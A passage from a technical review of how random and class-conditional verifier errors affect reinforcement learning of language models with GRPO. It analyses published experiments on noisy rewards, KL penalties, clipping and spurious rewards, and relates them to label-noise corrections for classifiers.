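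The general version is a replicator equation over several correct and wrong solution modes, with an extra factor because an ordinary gradient favours common modes. When J is positive, the most common correct mode gradually displaces the other correct ones, while the wrong modes become more equally common. Wrong answers disappear more slowly when they are spread over several modes. In this model, ten equally common wrong modes disappear late in training at 55% of the speed of a single one.

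In this model the last wrong answers disappear slowly. Write e = 1 − p for their share. If b is above zero, the verifier goes on rejecting some correct responses even when nearly all are correct, so σ settles at √(b(1 − b)). The equation becomes de/dt ≈ −ηJ e²/√(b(1 − b)), whose solution is

e ≈ √(b(1 − b)) / (η J t).

If b is zero, the verdicts become almost unanimous as wrong answers disappear, and σ shrinks towards √(J e). Dividing by this small number speeds up learning and gives

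e ≈ 4 / (η² J t²).

False positives affect these two decay rates only through J. If the update only subtracted the mean, the share of wrong answers would fall exponentially in both cases under the growth rule, because the natural gradient has no extra factor to slow the decline near 100% accuracy.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a run with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a clean one. This is exact for the plain gradient, but their GRPO equation implies a multiple that varies with accuracy. Dividing the equation's noisy rate by its clean rate gives κ, because the factors of p(1 − p) outside the normalisation cancel. For example, late in training with no false negatives, a run with J = 0.5 needs only 1.4 times as many steps as a clean one, because the time to reach a given e is proportional to 1/√J.

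The equation leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, the equilibrium is below 100% accuracy, which is one of several reasons why a real run can end below the clean level. According to Rad and colleagues, clipping does not change the equation when steps are small.

### Training on Python problems

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit-test verdicts as clean and flipped each one independently at chosen rates. Training used groups of eight responses per problem and no KL penalty, and it ran for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. They ran every setting with five random seeds and measured the share of 594 validation problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

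| J | a | b | Validation accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Across all rows, accuracy rose when J was positive, hardly moved when J was 0 and collapsed when J was negative. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy rewards would eventually reach the accuracy of those with clean rewards, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

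The collapse is larger than the two-type model predicts. In that model, J = −0.1 should reverse learning at well under a tenth of the clean speed. Yet clean training raised the language model's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers) by about 0.6, while the run at J = −0.1 lowered them by about 4.5. Rad and colleagues suggest that deteriorating models may write longer responses, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero, pushing the effective J further down. But even J = −1 would only reverse learning at the clean speed in the two-type model. Another possibility is that bad habits spread more easily than good ones, since learning to write code that does not run ruins every problem, while learning to solve one problem helps only with similar ones.

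*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also tested random false positives, at the same 20% and 50% rates as its false negatives but in separate runs. Egashira and colleagues describe the same delay for both errors, and the same caution applies to OLMo with b = 0.5. Because accuracy in their clean runs starts low and ends high, κ predicts that false positives slow training mainly at the start and false negatives mainly at the end.

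### Does the correlation factor explain the gap at J = 0.3?

At J = 0.3, the Python model reached 16.0% validation accuracy with false negatives only and 14.6% with false positives only. Rad and colleagues connect this gap to the late decay rates, but the run with false positives only should have the faster 1/t² decay, and it did worse. The decay rates also describe the last few wrong answers on a nearly mastered prompt, whereas these models still failed about 85% of the validation problems.

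The correlation factor κ at least gets the direction right. At 12.8% accuracy, it is 0.52 for the verifier with false negatives and 0.23 for the one with false positives. This explanation is an inference from the formula, not a finding by Rad and colleagues, and the large-group values don't fit all the results. They also give κ = 0.52 for the run at J = 0.7, so that run should have improved about as much as the run with false negatives at J = 0.3, but it gained 5.8 points while the run with false negatives gained 3.2.

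This conflict disappears when the calculation uses the actual group size. The table compares the average gradient for groups of eight, calculated at 12.8% accuracy, with each run's share of the clean improvement.

| Run | κ, large groups | Gradient factor, groups of eight | Share of clean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| J = 0.7, both errors | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| J = 0.3, false negatives only | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
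| J = 0.3, false positives only | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The predicted order of the two runs is now correct, but the predicted difference between them at J = 0.3 is smaller than the observed one. Noise could account for some of the remaining difference. By the 1/κ² rule, the run with false negatives needed about 3.7 times as many responses as clean training for an equally reliable update, and the run with false positives about 19 times as many.

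Problems that the model never solves would add to the difference. With false negatives only, all eight responses to such a problem fail and the group contributes nothing. With a = 0.7, about 94% of these groups receive mixed verdicts, so GRPO reinforces some wrong programs and suppresses others at random. An average accuracy of 12.8% is consistent with many such problems.

None of this establishes what caused the gap. The calculation assumes the model is equally accurate on every problem, but real problems vary, and those above 50% accuracy would favour the other verifier. Validation accuracy also need not rise in proportion to the size of the training gradient. The gap is only 1.4 points, or about eight validation problems, and the table of final scores gives averages over five runs without their standard deviations. Repeating the comparison with mean subtraction alone would make the two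 average gradients equal, so any remaining gap would have another cause, such as noise. Starting from a model that already solves most of the problems would be a stronger test, because κ implies that false positives should then do less harm than false negatives.

Gupta and Joshi cite this experiment to support the general claim that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J. The algebra supports that claim for hard prompts but not for easy ones. The algebra also bears on a disagreement they leave open, over whether to choose a verifier for its J or for its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. AceMath-7B-RM has J = 0.59 and few false positives, while a hypothetical verifier that makes both errors at a rate of 15% has J = 0.70. When the policy's accuracy is 10%, AceMath-7B-RM has the higher κ, 0.65 against 0.51. The hypothetical verifier is ahead at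 50%, 0.70 against 0.63, and further ahead at 90%, 0.51 against 0.35. If both verifiers' errors are random, the better choice depends on how often the policy already succeeds.

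## Training runs in which random errors lowered final accuracy

The algebra for random errors predicts that they slow learning but leave the best policy unchanged as long as the verifier's J is above zero. Three research teams tested this by flipping verdicts at random during training, and all three found that some noisy runs ended with lower accuracy than the clean run. The drops ranged from a fraction of a point to more than thirty points. The algebra leaves out short training, the KL penalty and clipping, each of which can lower final accuracy when verdicts are noisy.

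### Flips shared by a group and flips for single responses

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. They trained on 374 problems, validated on 90, sampled 16 responses per problem and used no KL penalty. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, so it was not strictly pass or fail. A response without a code block received −0.25 regardless of the noise.

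They flipped test results at the same rate f in both directions, which gives J = 1 − 2f, and drew new flips each time a problem came up. The flips were either independent or shared. In the coarsest version, one random draw decided whether to invert every test result for all 16 responses. Each cell in the table shows the best validation score for f = 0.10, then the score at the last common checkpoint.

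| Noise at f = 0.10 | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900, 0.884 | 0.905, 0.884 |
| Whole group inverted together | 0.891, 0.883 | 0.900, 0.895 |
| One test inverted for the whole group | 0.893, 0.881 | 0.891, 0.869 |
| Each response inverted separately | 0.864, 0.863 | 0.866, 0.835 |
| Each test result inverted separately | 0.854, 0.852 | 0.875, 0.864 |

Inverting the rewards for a whole group did little harm, while inverting them for single responses lowered accuracy at the last checkpoint by 2 to 5 points. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two seeds, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

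GRPO's normalisation is one possible reason for the difference. Changing every reward in a group from r to 1 − r leaves the standard deviation the same and reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to a fraction f of groups, the average advantage is (1 − f)A − fA = (1 − 2f)A, where A is the clean advantage and 1 − 2f is J. Separate flips also widen the spread of rewards within a group, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the factor falls from J to κ. For pass/fail rewards at 90% accuracy and f = 0.10, J is 0.80 and κ is 0.62.

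Problems the model has mastered add to the gap. At 99% accuracy, only 15% of groups of 16 responses contain a wrong one, and the other 85% contribute nothing to the update. Inverting every verdict in a group doesn't change that, because the verdicts still all match. Flipping each verdict independently with 10% probability produces mixed verdicts in 84% of groups, and most of these push correct responses up or down at random.

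In their largest sweep, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with whole-group flips, using three to six seeds per noise rate. The scores below are averages over two fixed late checkpoints, so they do not depend on selecting each run's best checkpoint.

| f | J | Late score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
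| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

Up to f = 0.20, the observed loss is under a point, though the intervals include losses of up to about 4 points. The loss at f = 0.40 is clear. The average peak at f = 0.40 stayed at 0.817 when later evaluations were included from runs that continued past the common checkpoint at step 259. This is only weak evidence that the errors did more than delay learning, because not every run continued.

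At f = 0.40, the errors mainly made the model less consistent. The share of problems solved on a single attempt peaked at 75.6%, against 81.4% with clean rewards, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts peaked at 89.4% in both cases. By contrast, in the arithmetic experiments described earlier, heavy noise also left OLMo3-7B with more problems entirely unsolved.

Two smaller checks were less informative. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B peaked at 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with f = 0.30, from one seed each and with a different training algorithm. On MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training even with clean rewards, so its final scores are weak evidence about the effect of noise.

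Gupta and Joshi cite this work for the advice to favour a verifier's precision. Its current version gives no such advice and explains why its experiment could not support any. In that experiment, one random draw per group decided whether all passes became fails, and a second decided whether all fails became passes. If only one of these flips happened, every response got the same reward and the group dropped out. If both happened, the advantages changed sign. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.40, 57% of groups keep their advantages, 2% reverse them and 41% drop out. Swapping a and b gives the same percentages, so this design cannot show which error is worse.

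### Losses of up to 30.7 points

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses when they flipped each response's verdict independently. They trained several small models with Dr. GRPO, using five responses per problem, a KL penalty of weight 0.01, no clipping and ten passes through the data. The table shows final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The corrected columns show results with their method of compensating for known error rates.

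| a, b | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 74.3 | | 65.7 | |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Accuracy falls steadily as J falls for both models, and the largest loss is 30.7 points. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the results depend far more on the model. At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2, less than the 1.8 it lost at J = 0.7. One possible reason is that Llama-3.2-3B gained little from training even without noise, which would leave little improvement for noise to reduce. Checking this would require accuracy before training, which the published comparison omits.

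Each setting also used a single fixed seed. The corrected Llama-3.2-1B run at J = 0.7 finished 5.3 points above the clean run, although the correction can at best recover what clean rewards provide. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the gap, and repeated runs would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

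Correction also helped with the three reward models from the previous section. The largest gain in mathematics was 6.7 points, from 52.5% to 59.2%, for Llama-3.2-1B with AceMath-7B-RM. The largest gain in coding was 1.5 points.

### More responses per problem

If random errors only add noise and delay, more computation should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. They varied both error rates from 0 to 0.5 and sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses per problem, for a total of 108 runs per model. Each run used GRPO with clipping, a KL penalty of weight 0.01, one seed and one pass through the data.

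They conclude that more responses raise accuracy but cannot remove the gap caused by noise, and that false negatives do more harm than false positives. Both conclusions lean on an equation that they fitted to the final accuracies. For the 1.5B model, with K responses per problem, it is

accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.0344 log₂K + 0.565a + 0.577b − 0.936a² − 1.052b² − 1.978ab.

In the equation, each doubling of K adds 3.4 points at every noise level. The equation has no term that combines K with the error rates, so the predicted gap between noisy and clean runs is the same for every K. We therefore cannot use it to tell whether extra responses narrow that gap.

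A second sweep, with equal error rates in both directions and 4 to 64 responses, tested more directly whether extra responses can offset noise. The 1.5B model with 30% errors and 64 responses beat the clean run with 4 responses, and the 0.5B model did the same at 40% errors. Extra responses can therefore offset noise relative to a clean run with few responses. With the same number of responses, the noisy runs usually stayed behind the clean ones, although the larger model's accuracy levelled off at low noise and high response counts, so noisier runs could catch up.

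The claim about false negatives is weaker. The table shows the fitted equations' predicted change in accuracy, in points, relative to a clean verifier.

| Errors | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4, b = 0 | +7.6 | −9.7 |
| a = 0, b = 0.4 | +6.2 | −5.3 |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.4 | −17.8 | −29.9 |

For the 1.5B model, either error alone appears to help by nearly the same amount. The equation fitted by Mitsuhashi and colleagues predicts that, with no false positives, accuracy rises until the false-negative rate b reaches 0.27. This contradicts their inference that false negatives always hurt, which they present alongside a predicted optimum at 30% false positives and no false negatives. The coefficients for b and the false-positive rate a are so similar that the prediction depends almost entirely on a + b, which is 1 − J.

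The apparent benefit of moderate noise may come from fitting a quadratic curve. If accuracy stays nearly flat at first and then drops steeply as J approaches zero, a quadratic can fit the drop only by rising beforehand. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also urge caution about the optimum. They suggest that false positives might regularise training, citing a paper by Plesner and colleagues whose current version describes any such benefit as untested.

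According to the equation, false positives harm the 0.5B model more than false negatives do. The correlation factor κ predicts this for a model that solves fewer than half of the problems, and the 0.5B model's fitted accuracy is 40% with clean rewards and eight responses. The 1.5B model starts from 61%, and false negatives harm it slightly more, as κ also predicts. Each setting was run with only one seed, so these results are suggestive at most.

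None of these runs was designed to measure the effect of longer training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass through the training data because the training reward had levelled off by then in preliminary runs. But their learning curves show that noisier runs take considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy.

### Stopping early and staying close to the reference model

The simplest way for slower learning to lower final accuracy is through a limited training budget. Under the growth rule, the odds of a correct response after training time t are the starting odds multiplied by exp(Jt). If training starts at 20% accuracy and stops at t = 2, clean rewards (J = 1) give odds of 0.25 × exp(2) = 1.85, or 65% accuracy. At J = 0.7, the odds are 0.25 × exp(1.4) = 1.01, or 50% accuracy. More training at J = 0.7 would close this gap.

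A KL penalty can produce the same gap permanently. With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

V − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before training. The policy that maximises this is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(m(x,y)/β). With random errors, m is 1 − b for every correct response and a for every wrong one. Dividing the total probability of correct responses by that of wrong ones gives

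odds of a correct response = reference odds × exp((1 − b)/β) / exp(a/β) = reference odds × exp(J/β).

Noise has the same effect on the optimum as raising the penalty weight from β to β/J with a clean verifier. For a reference accuracy of 20% and β = 0.5, the optimum is again 65% with clean rewards and 50% at J = 0.7. These figures match the earlier ones because the two formulas are identical when t = 1/β, so the table covers both cases, always starting from 20%.

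| J | β = 0.5, or stopping at t = 2 | β = 0.1, or t = 10 | β = 0.01, or t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 65% | 99.98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 40% | 99.98% |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the KL-regularised result. El Mansouri and colleagues analyse a sequence of updates in which each policy solves the penalised problem using the standard deviation of the previous policy's rewards. The exponent becomes J/(β√(q(1 − q))), where q is the share of accepted responses. They prove that if J is positive, the sequence with reward errors settles at a lower accuracy than the sequence without them, but always at a higher accuracy than the reference model.

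With β = 0.5, a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a reference accuracy of 20%, this sequence settles at 84%, while the clean one settles near 100%. In the clean case, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as accuracy rises, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. This effect stops early in the noisy case because the verdicts never become unanimous.

The formula alone does not explain the large observed losses. Plesner and colleagues used no KL penalty. The other two teams used a KL weight of β = 0.01, at which the formula predicts almost no loss, even at J = 0.1 (last column of the table).

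However, the table is for a policy that changes only in how often it answers correctly. A real model also changes its wording, length and style as it learns, and the KL penalty applies to those changes too. Suppose a change in the policy raises accuracy by 50 percentage points but adds 10 to the KL divergence. With β = 0.01, the penalty increases by 0.1. The average reward rises by 0.5 with clean verdicts but by only 0.05 at J = 0.1, which is less than the added penalty.

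The effect of correction hints at how much the penalty mattered. In Dr. GRPO, the correction divides each centred reward by J. AdamW would cancel most of the effect of scaling the whole gradient, but this division scales only the reward term, so its main effect should be the same as lowering β to βJ. Correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 15.5 points at J = 0.5. Either the penalty limited learning much more than the table suggests, or single runs vary by many points. Repeating the uncorrected run with β = 0.005 would show which explanation is right, because that run should match the corrected one.

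### What clipping changes

Training usually updates the policy several times from each batch of responses. Plesner and colleagues made eight updates per batch, each using 96 of the batch's 768 responses. After the first update, the policy no longer matches the one that generated the responses. Clipping limits this mismatch through the ratio s, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the response was sampled. In their runs, a positive advantage stopped pushing a token's probability up once s exceeded 1.28, and a negative advantage stopped pushing it down once s fell below 0.80.

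Clipping breaks the exact scaling by J. For example, a token with s = 1.4 and a clean advantage of +1 has zero gradient with respect to s under clean rewards, because it has already passed the upper limit. If the whole group's rewards are inverted together with probability 0.3, the advantage is −1 in those cases, and clipping does not block the gradient that lowers s. The average gradient is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3, whereas scaling by J = 0.4 would predict 0.4 × 0 = 0.

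Plesner and colleagues prove the general result for whole-group flips. If ℓ(s, A) is the clipped objective for one token and D(s) is the distance from s to the allowed interval, then

expected objective = (1 − 2f) ℓ(s, A) − f |A| D(s).

The first term is the scaling by J. The second term pulls the ratio back towards the interval and is zero when the ratio is inside it, so the scaling is exact for the first update from each batch. The proof leaves out the format penalty, which the noise never flips.

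El Mansouri and colleagues tested clipping directly in 50-step runs of Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, without correction.

| Limits on the ratio | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| 0.80 to 1.20 | 57.0 | 53.8 | 48.5 |
| 0.90 to 1.15 | 50.3 | 43.6 | 34.4 |

Both moderate clipping settings raised accuracy by about 6 points, while the tightest lowered it. At J = 0.5, the two moderately clipped runs ended at 52.8% and 53.8% after 50 steps, about the same as the 53.0% the unclipped run reached after ten passes. Gupta and Joshi infer that part of the loss in the main experiments may come from training without clipping.

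Moderate clipping did little to reduce the effect of noise. Between J = 0.7 and J = 0.3, accuracy fell by 9.5 points without clipping and by 9.7 and 8.4 points with the moderate limits. The comparison includes no runs without reward errors, so clipping may help this model at every noise level. Even with the 0.80 to 1.20 limits, correction added 4 to 8 points.

### Random rewards at J = 0

Without clipping, the average gradient from the verdicts is zero at J = 0. Plesner and colleagues tested this case by setting f = 0.50. Qwen3 8B started at 0.487, and the runs peaked at an average of 0.599. Scores could still rise because the fixed penalty for missing code taught the model to produce a code block. Without a useful correctness signal, the runs later drifted far apart, with late scores averaging 0.355 and a standard deviation of 0.339 across four seeds.

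A well-known result seems to contradict the algebra. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

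The first is clipping, which *Spurious Rewards* argues produces the gains by amplifying the model's existing tendency towards code-style reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the proposed bias, in which an upper limit on the ratio allows larger absolute increases for tokens that are already likely. With a limit of 1.2, one update batch can raise a token at 50% to 60%, but a token at 1% only to 1.2%. The extra term in the formula above also pushes rare tokens back up after a fall and back down after a rise, but it can only push a token that starts at 90% back up, because that token can never reach a ratio of 1.2. If the model's most likely style of reasoning is also its most accurate, reinforcing that style raises accuracy without any information from the rewards.

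The second explanation is benchmark contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of each problem's text, could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 scores overstate what the model learned. It does not explain how random rewards bring out a memorised answer, so contamination and clipping could both contribute.

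The third explanation is the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi summarise *Exploration vs Exploitation* as finding that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. The second finding is evidence against explaining the gains by Qwen's training data alone. But an explanation based on model strength must also show how random rewards improve a model, because their average unclipped gradient is zero for both strong and weak models.

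*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that further pre-training on mathematics made a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does. Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text. The Llama result supports the idea that prior knowledge determines how well a model learns despite poor rewards. It does not show whether skill or memory is responsible, since more mathematical text can provide both.

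Random rewards do not help every Qwen model on every task. In the Python experiments by Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points with random rewards (J = 0). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, though, a gain under a noisy verifier is poor evidence that the model learned from the verdicts. If a verifier with J = 0.3 produced a 20-point gain there, we would need a matching run with random rewards to tell how much of it came from the verifier.

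## Class-conditional label noise and the corrections taken from it

El Mansouri and colleagues applied a correction for known error rates that has the same form as one statisticians developed for classifiers. A classifier assigns inputs to classes, such as emails to "spam" or "ordinary", and learns from examples that people have labelled, sometimes wrongly. Those labels follow the same equation as a verifier's verdicts. But unequal error rates can change which classifier is best without changing which policy is best, so a correction that a classifier needs may not help a policy.

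### One equation for labels and rewards

In 1988 Angluin and Laird proposed the simplest model, random classification noise, which flips each label independently with the same probability, below one half. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studied the class-conditional version, in which the two classes have different flip rates.

Let η(x) be the probability that email x really is spam. Let a be the probability that an ordinary email gets a spam label, and b the probability that a spam email gets an ordinary one. An email can end up with a spam label because it is spam and keeps its label, or because it is ordinary and the noise flips it. Adding the two gives

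P(spam label | x) = (1 − b) η(x) + a (1 − η(x)) = a + J η(x).

The average observed reward is a + J R*, which is the same function with R* in place of η(x). In both problems, the noise multiplies the true quantity by J, which compresses it, and then adds a. If J is positive, the ranking stays the same.

Some measures of a classifier depend only on such rankings. One is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen spam email scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues showed in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) that we can optimise AUC on noisy labels without knowing either label error rate. The same is true of balanced error, the average of the classifier's error rates on the two classes. They also showed how to estimate the label error rates from a model trained on the noisy labels. If some emails are certainly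 spam and others certainly ordinary, the predicted probability of a spam label runs from a to 1 − b, so we can calculate both rates from its minimum and maximum.

### A classifier has a cut-off and a policy does not

Standard classification accuracy is less robust to this noise. Suppose the noise turns 40% of spam labels into ordinary ones but never the reverse, so a = 0 and b = 0.4. Take 1,000 similar emails, of which 700 are spam. After the noise, 420 carry a spam label and 580 an ordinary one. A classifier that predicts the more common label labels them all ordinary and gets 700 wrong.

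In general, a classifier trained to match the noisy labels predicts spam when a + Jη is above 0.5, or equivalently when η is above (0.5 − a)/J. With a = 0 and b = 0.4, that threshold is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, so the classifier flags an email only if it is more than about 83% likely to be spam. Natarajan and colleagues derive this shift and show how to undo it by moving the cut-off for the probability of a noisy spam label from 0.5 to (1 + a − b)/2.

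| a | b | True probability at the 0.5 cut-off | Cut-off that restores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Equal error rates leave the cut-off where it was, because they pull high and low probabilities towards 0.5 by the same proportion. Weighting the two kinds of mistake differently provably has the same effect as moving the cut-off. With b = 0.4, the training loss should weight a missed spam label by 0.7 and a false alarm by 0.3, because an email labelled ordinary may well be spam.

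Suppose a policy chooses between two ways of solving a problem, one right 70% of the time and the other 50%. If the verifier rejects 40% of correct answers, the pass rates fall to 42% and 30%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, but the first method still passes more often. It doesn't matter that both rates are below one half, because the policy gradient depends on differences in reward between responses, not on a fixed threshold. The gradient is linear in the reward, so the noise only scales it by J.

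This result also holds for policies that cannot represent every behaviour. For each policy, the observed objective is a plus J times the clean one, so noise preserves the ranking of the policies the model can reach. Classifiers have no such general guarantee. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that linear classifiers trained with a common family of convex losses can perform close to random guessing, even when the flip rates are equal.

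### Backward and forward correction

Moving the cut-off repairs the decision, but someone who wants accurate probabilities has to change the loss. Natarajan and colleagues do this by constructing a loss for noisy labels whose average equals the loss on the true label. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are a prediction's losses when the label is 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

label 1: [ (1 − a) ℓ₁ − b ℓ₀ ] / J

label 0: [ (1 − b) ℓ₀ − a ℓ₁ ] / J.

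We can check this for a true positive by weighting the first line by 1 − b and the second by b. The ℓ₀ terms cancel, and the coefficients of ℓ₁ add up to [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab]/J = J/J = 1. Dividing by J makes the corrected loss more sensitive to small changes in the prediction, so their guarantee weakens as J approaches zero. Still, on a synthetic dataset their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

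Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, applied this idea to neural networks with many classes. They collect the flip rates in a matrix T, which for two classes is

T = [ 1 − a, a ; b, 1 − b ],

where each row is a true class and each column an observed one. Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, and with two classes it gives exactly the formula above. Forward correction leaves the loss alone and applies the noise to the model's predictions instead. If the model gives an email a 70% chance of being spam and b = 0.4, forward correction compares the noisy label with 42%. The prediction that best fits the noisy labels is then the true probability.

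Forward correction often did better in their experiments. They point out that backward correction sums losses whose coefficients can differ by orders of magnitude, which makes optimisation harder, whereas forward-corrected predictions stay between 0 and 1.

### Error rates that vary between inputs

Patrini and colleagues left open whether their method could handle noise that depends on the individual input. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan worked out what still holds under such noise. If a(x) and b(x) are the error rates for input x, the probability of a positive label becomes a(x) + [1 − a(x) − b(x)] η(x). The noise still shifts and compresses η(x), but by amounts that depend on the input.

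Suppose first that the two rates are equal for each input and always below one half. The noise then moves every probability closer to 0.5 but never past it, so the best classifier stays the same. The ranking of inputs by probability can still change. An input with η = 0.9 and a 40% flip rate gets a positive label 58% of the time, while one with η = 0.7 and a 10% flip rate gets one 66% of the time. The best classifier still correctly labels both positive, since both remain above 0.5, but the input with the lower η now ranks higher.

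To preserve the order, the noise has to depend on the difficulty of the input. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that the order is preserved when three conditions hold: the flip rates depend on a score that ranks inputs as η does; they are highest where η is near one half and fall towards both extremes; and the positive flip rate minus the negative one never rises with the score. Human annotators might roughly satisfy these conditions, since they disagree most about borderline cases. The example above breaks the second condition, because the input with η = 0.9 is noisier than the one with η = 0.7.

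Policy training depends on the order of the pass rates. If the two inputs were solution methods that were right 90% and 70% of the time, training would favour the second, because it passes 66% of the time and the first only 58%. This kind of noise therefore doesn't harm a classifier's decisions but can mislead policy training, which is the reverse of what unequal class-conditional rates do.

The usual assumption, that a(x) + b(x) is below 1 for every input, does not protect a policy either. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of correct decimal answers and 50% of wrong answers that contain a certain phrase. If a(x) = 0.1 for decimals and b(x) = 0.2 for answers with the phrase, the sums are 0.8 and 0.7, so both formats satisfy the assumption. But a policy can give either kind of answer to the same prompt, and the wrong one passes more often.

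### Data that the learner produces

All these results assume that label noise doesn't change the distribution of inputs. That is reasonable for a fixed set of emails. If annotators always mislabel emails with a certain phrase, and 1% of emails contain it, a classifier that learns the mistake misclassifies about 1% of similar emails. But a policy generates the responses that are labeled, so if the phrase helps them pass, the policy can go from using it in 1% of its responses to using it in all of them.

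A large network trained on a fixed dataset sees the same wrong label on every pass and can eventually memorise it. *Label Noise* (2023) reports that networks overfit even with forward-corrected losses, and proposes to stop the training loss from falling below the minimum achievable under the noise. Memorising single verdicts is less of a danger in RLVR, because the model writes new responses at every step and rarely repeats a long one word for word. The model can still learn a pattern from the verifier's errors if many responses share it.

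### The first transfer to reinforcement learning

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapt the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues to rewards. They replace each observed reward with a surrogate whose average is the true reward. When the true rewards are 1 and 0, the surrogate is (1 − a)/J after a pass and −a/J after a fail. They prove that Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action, still converges to the best policy with these surrogates. With two reward levels, their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/J².

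Their clearest experiment used CartPole, a game in which the player moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for each step, up to 200. The noise turns some of these rewards into −1. At a noise rate of 0.1, correction made little difference to plain Q-learning, which scored 170.0 without it and 165.8 with it. At 0.7, correction raised Q-learning's score from 56.6 to 177.6, and raised the score of DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, from 11.8 to 195.2.

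In CartPole, the policy controls how many steps an episode lasts, so a shift in the reward does not cancel, because longer episodes collect it more often. If the noise turns a +1 into a −1 with probability e, the average reward per step is 1 − 2e. At e = 0.7 that is −0.4, so the best way to raise the observed total is to drop the pole quickly. The surrogate solves this by restoring the average to +1 per step. In RLVR, a language model that receives one verdict per response does not have this problem, because every response collects the shift exactly once.

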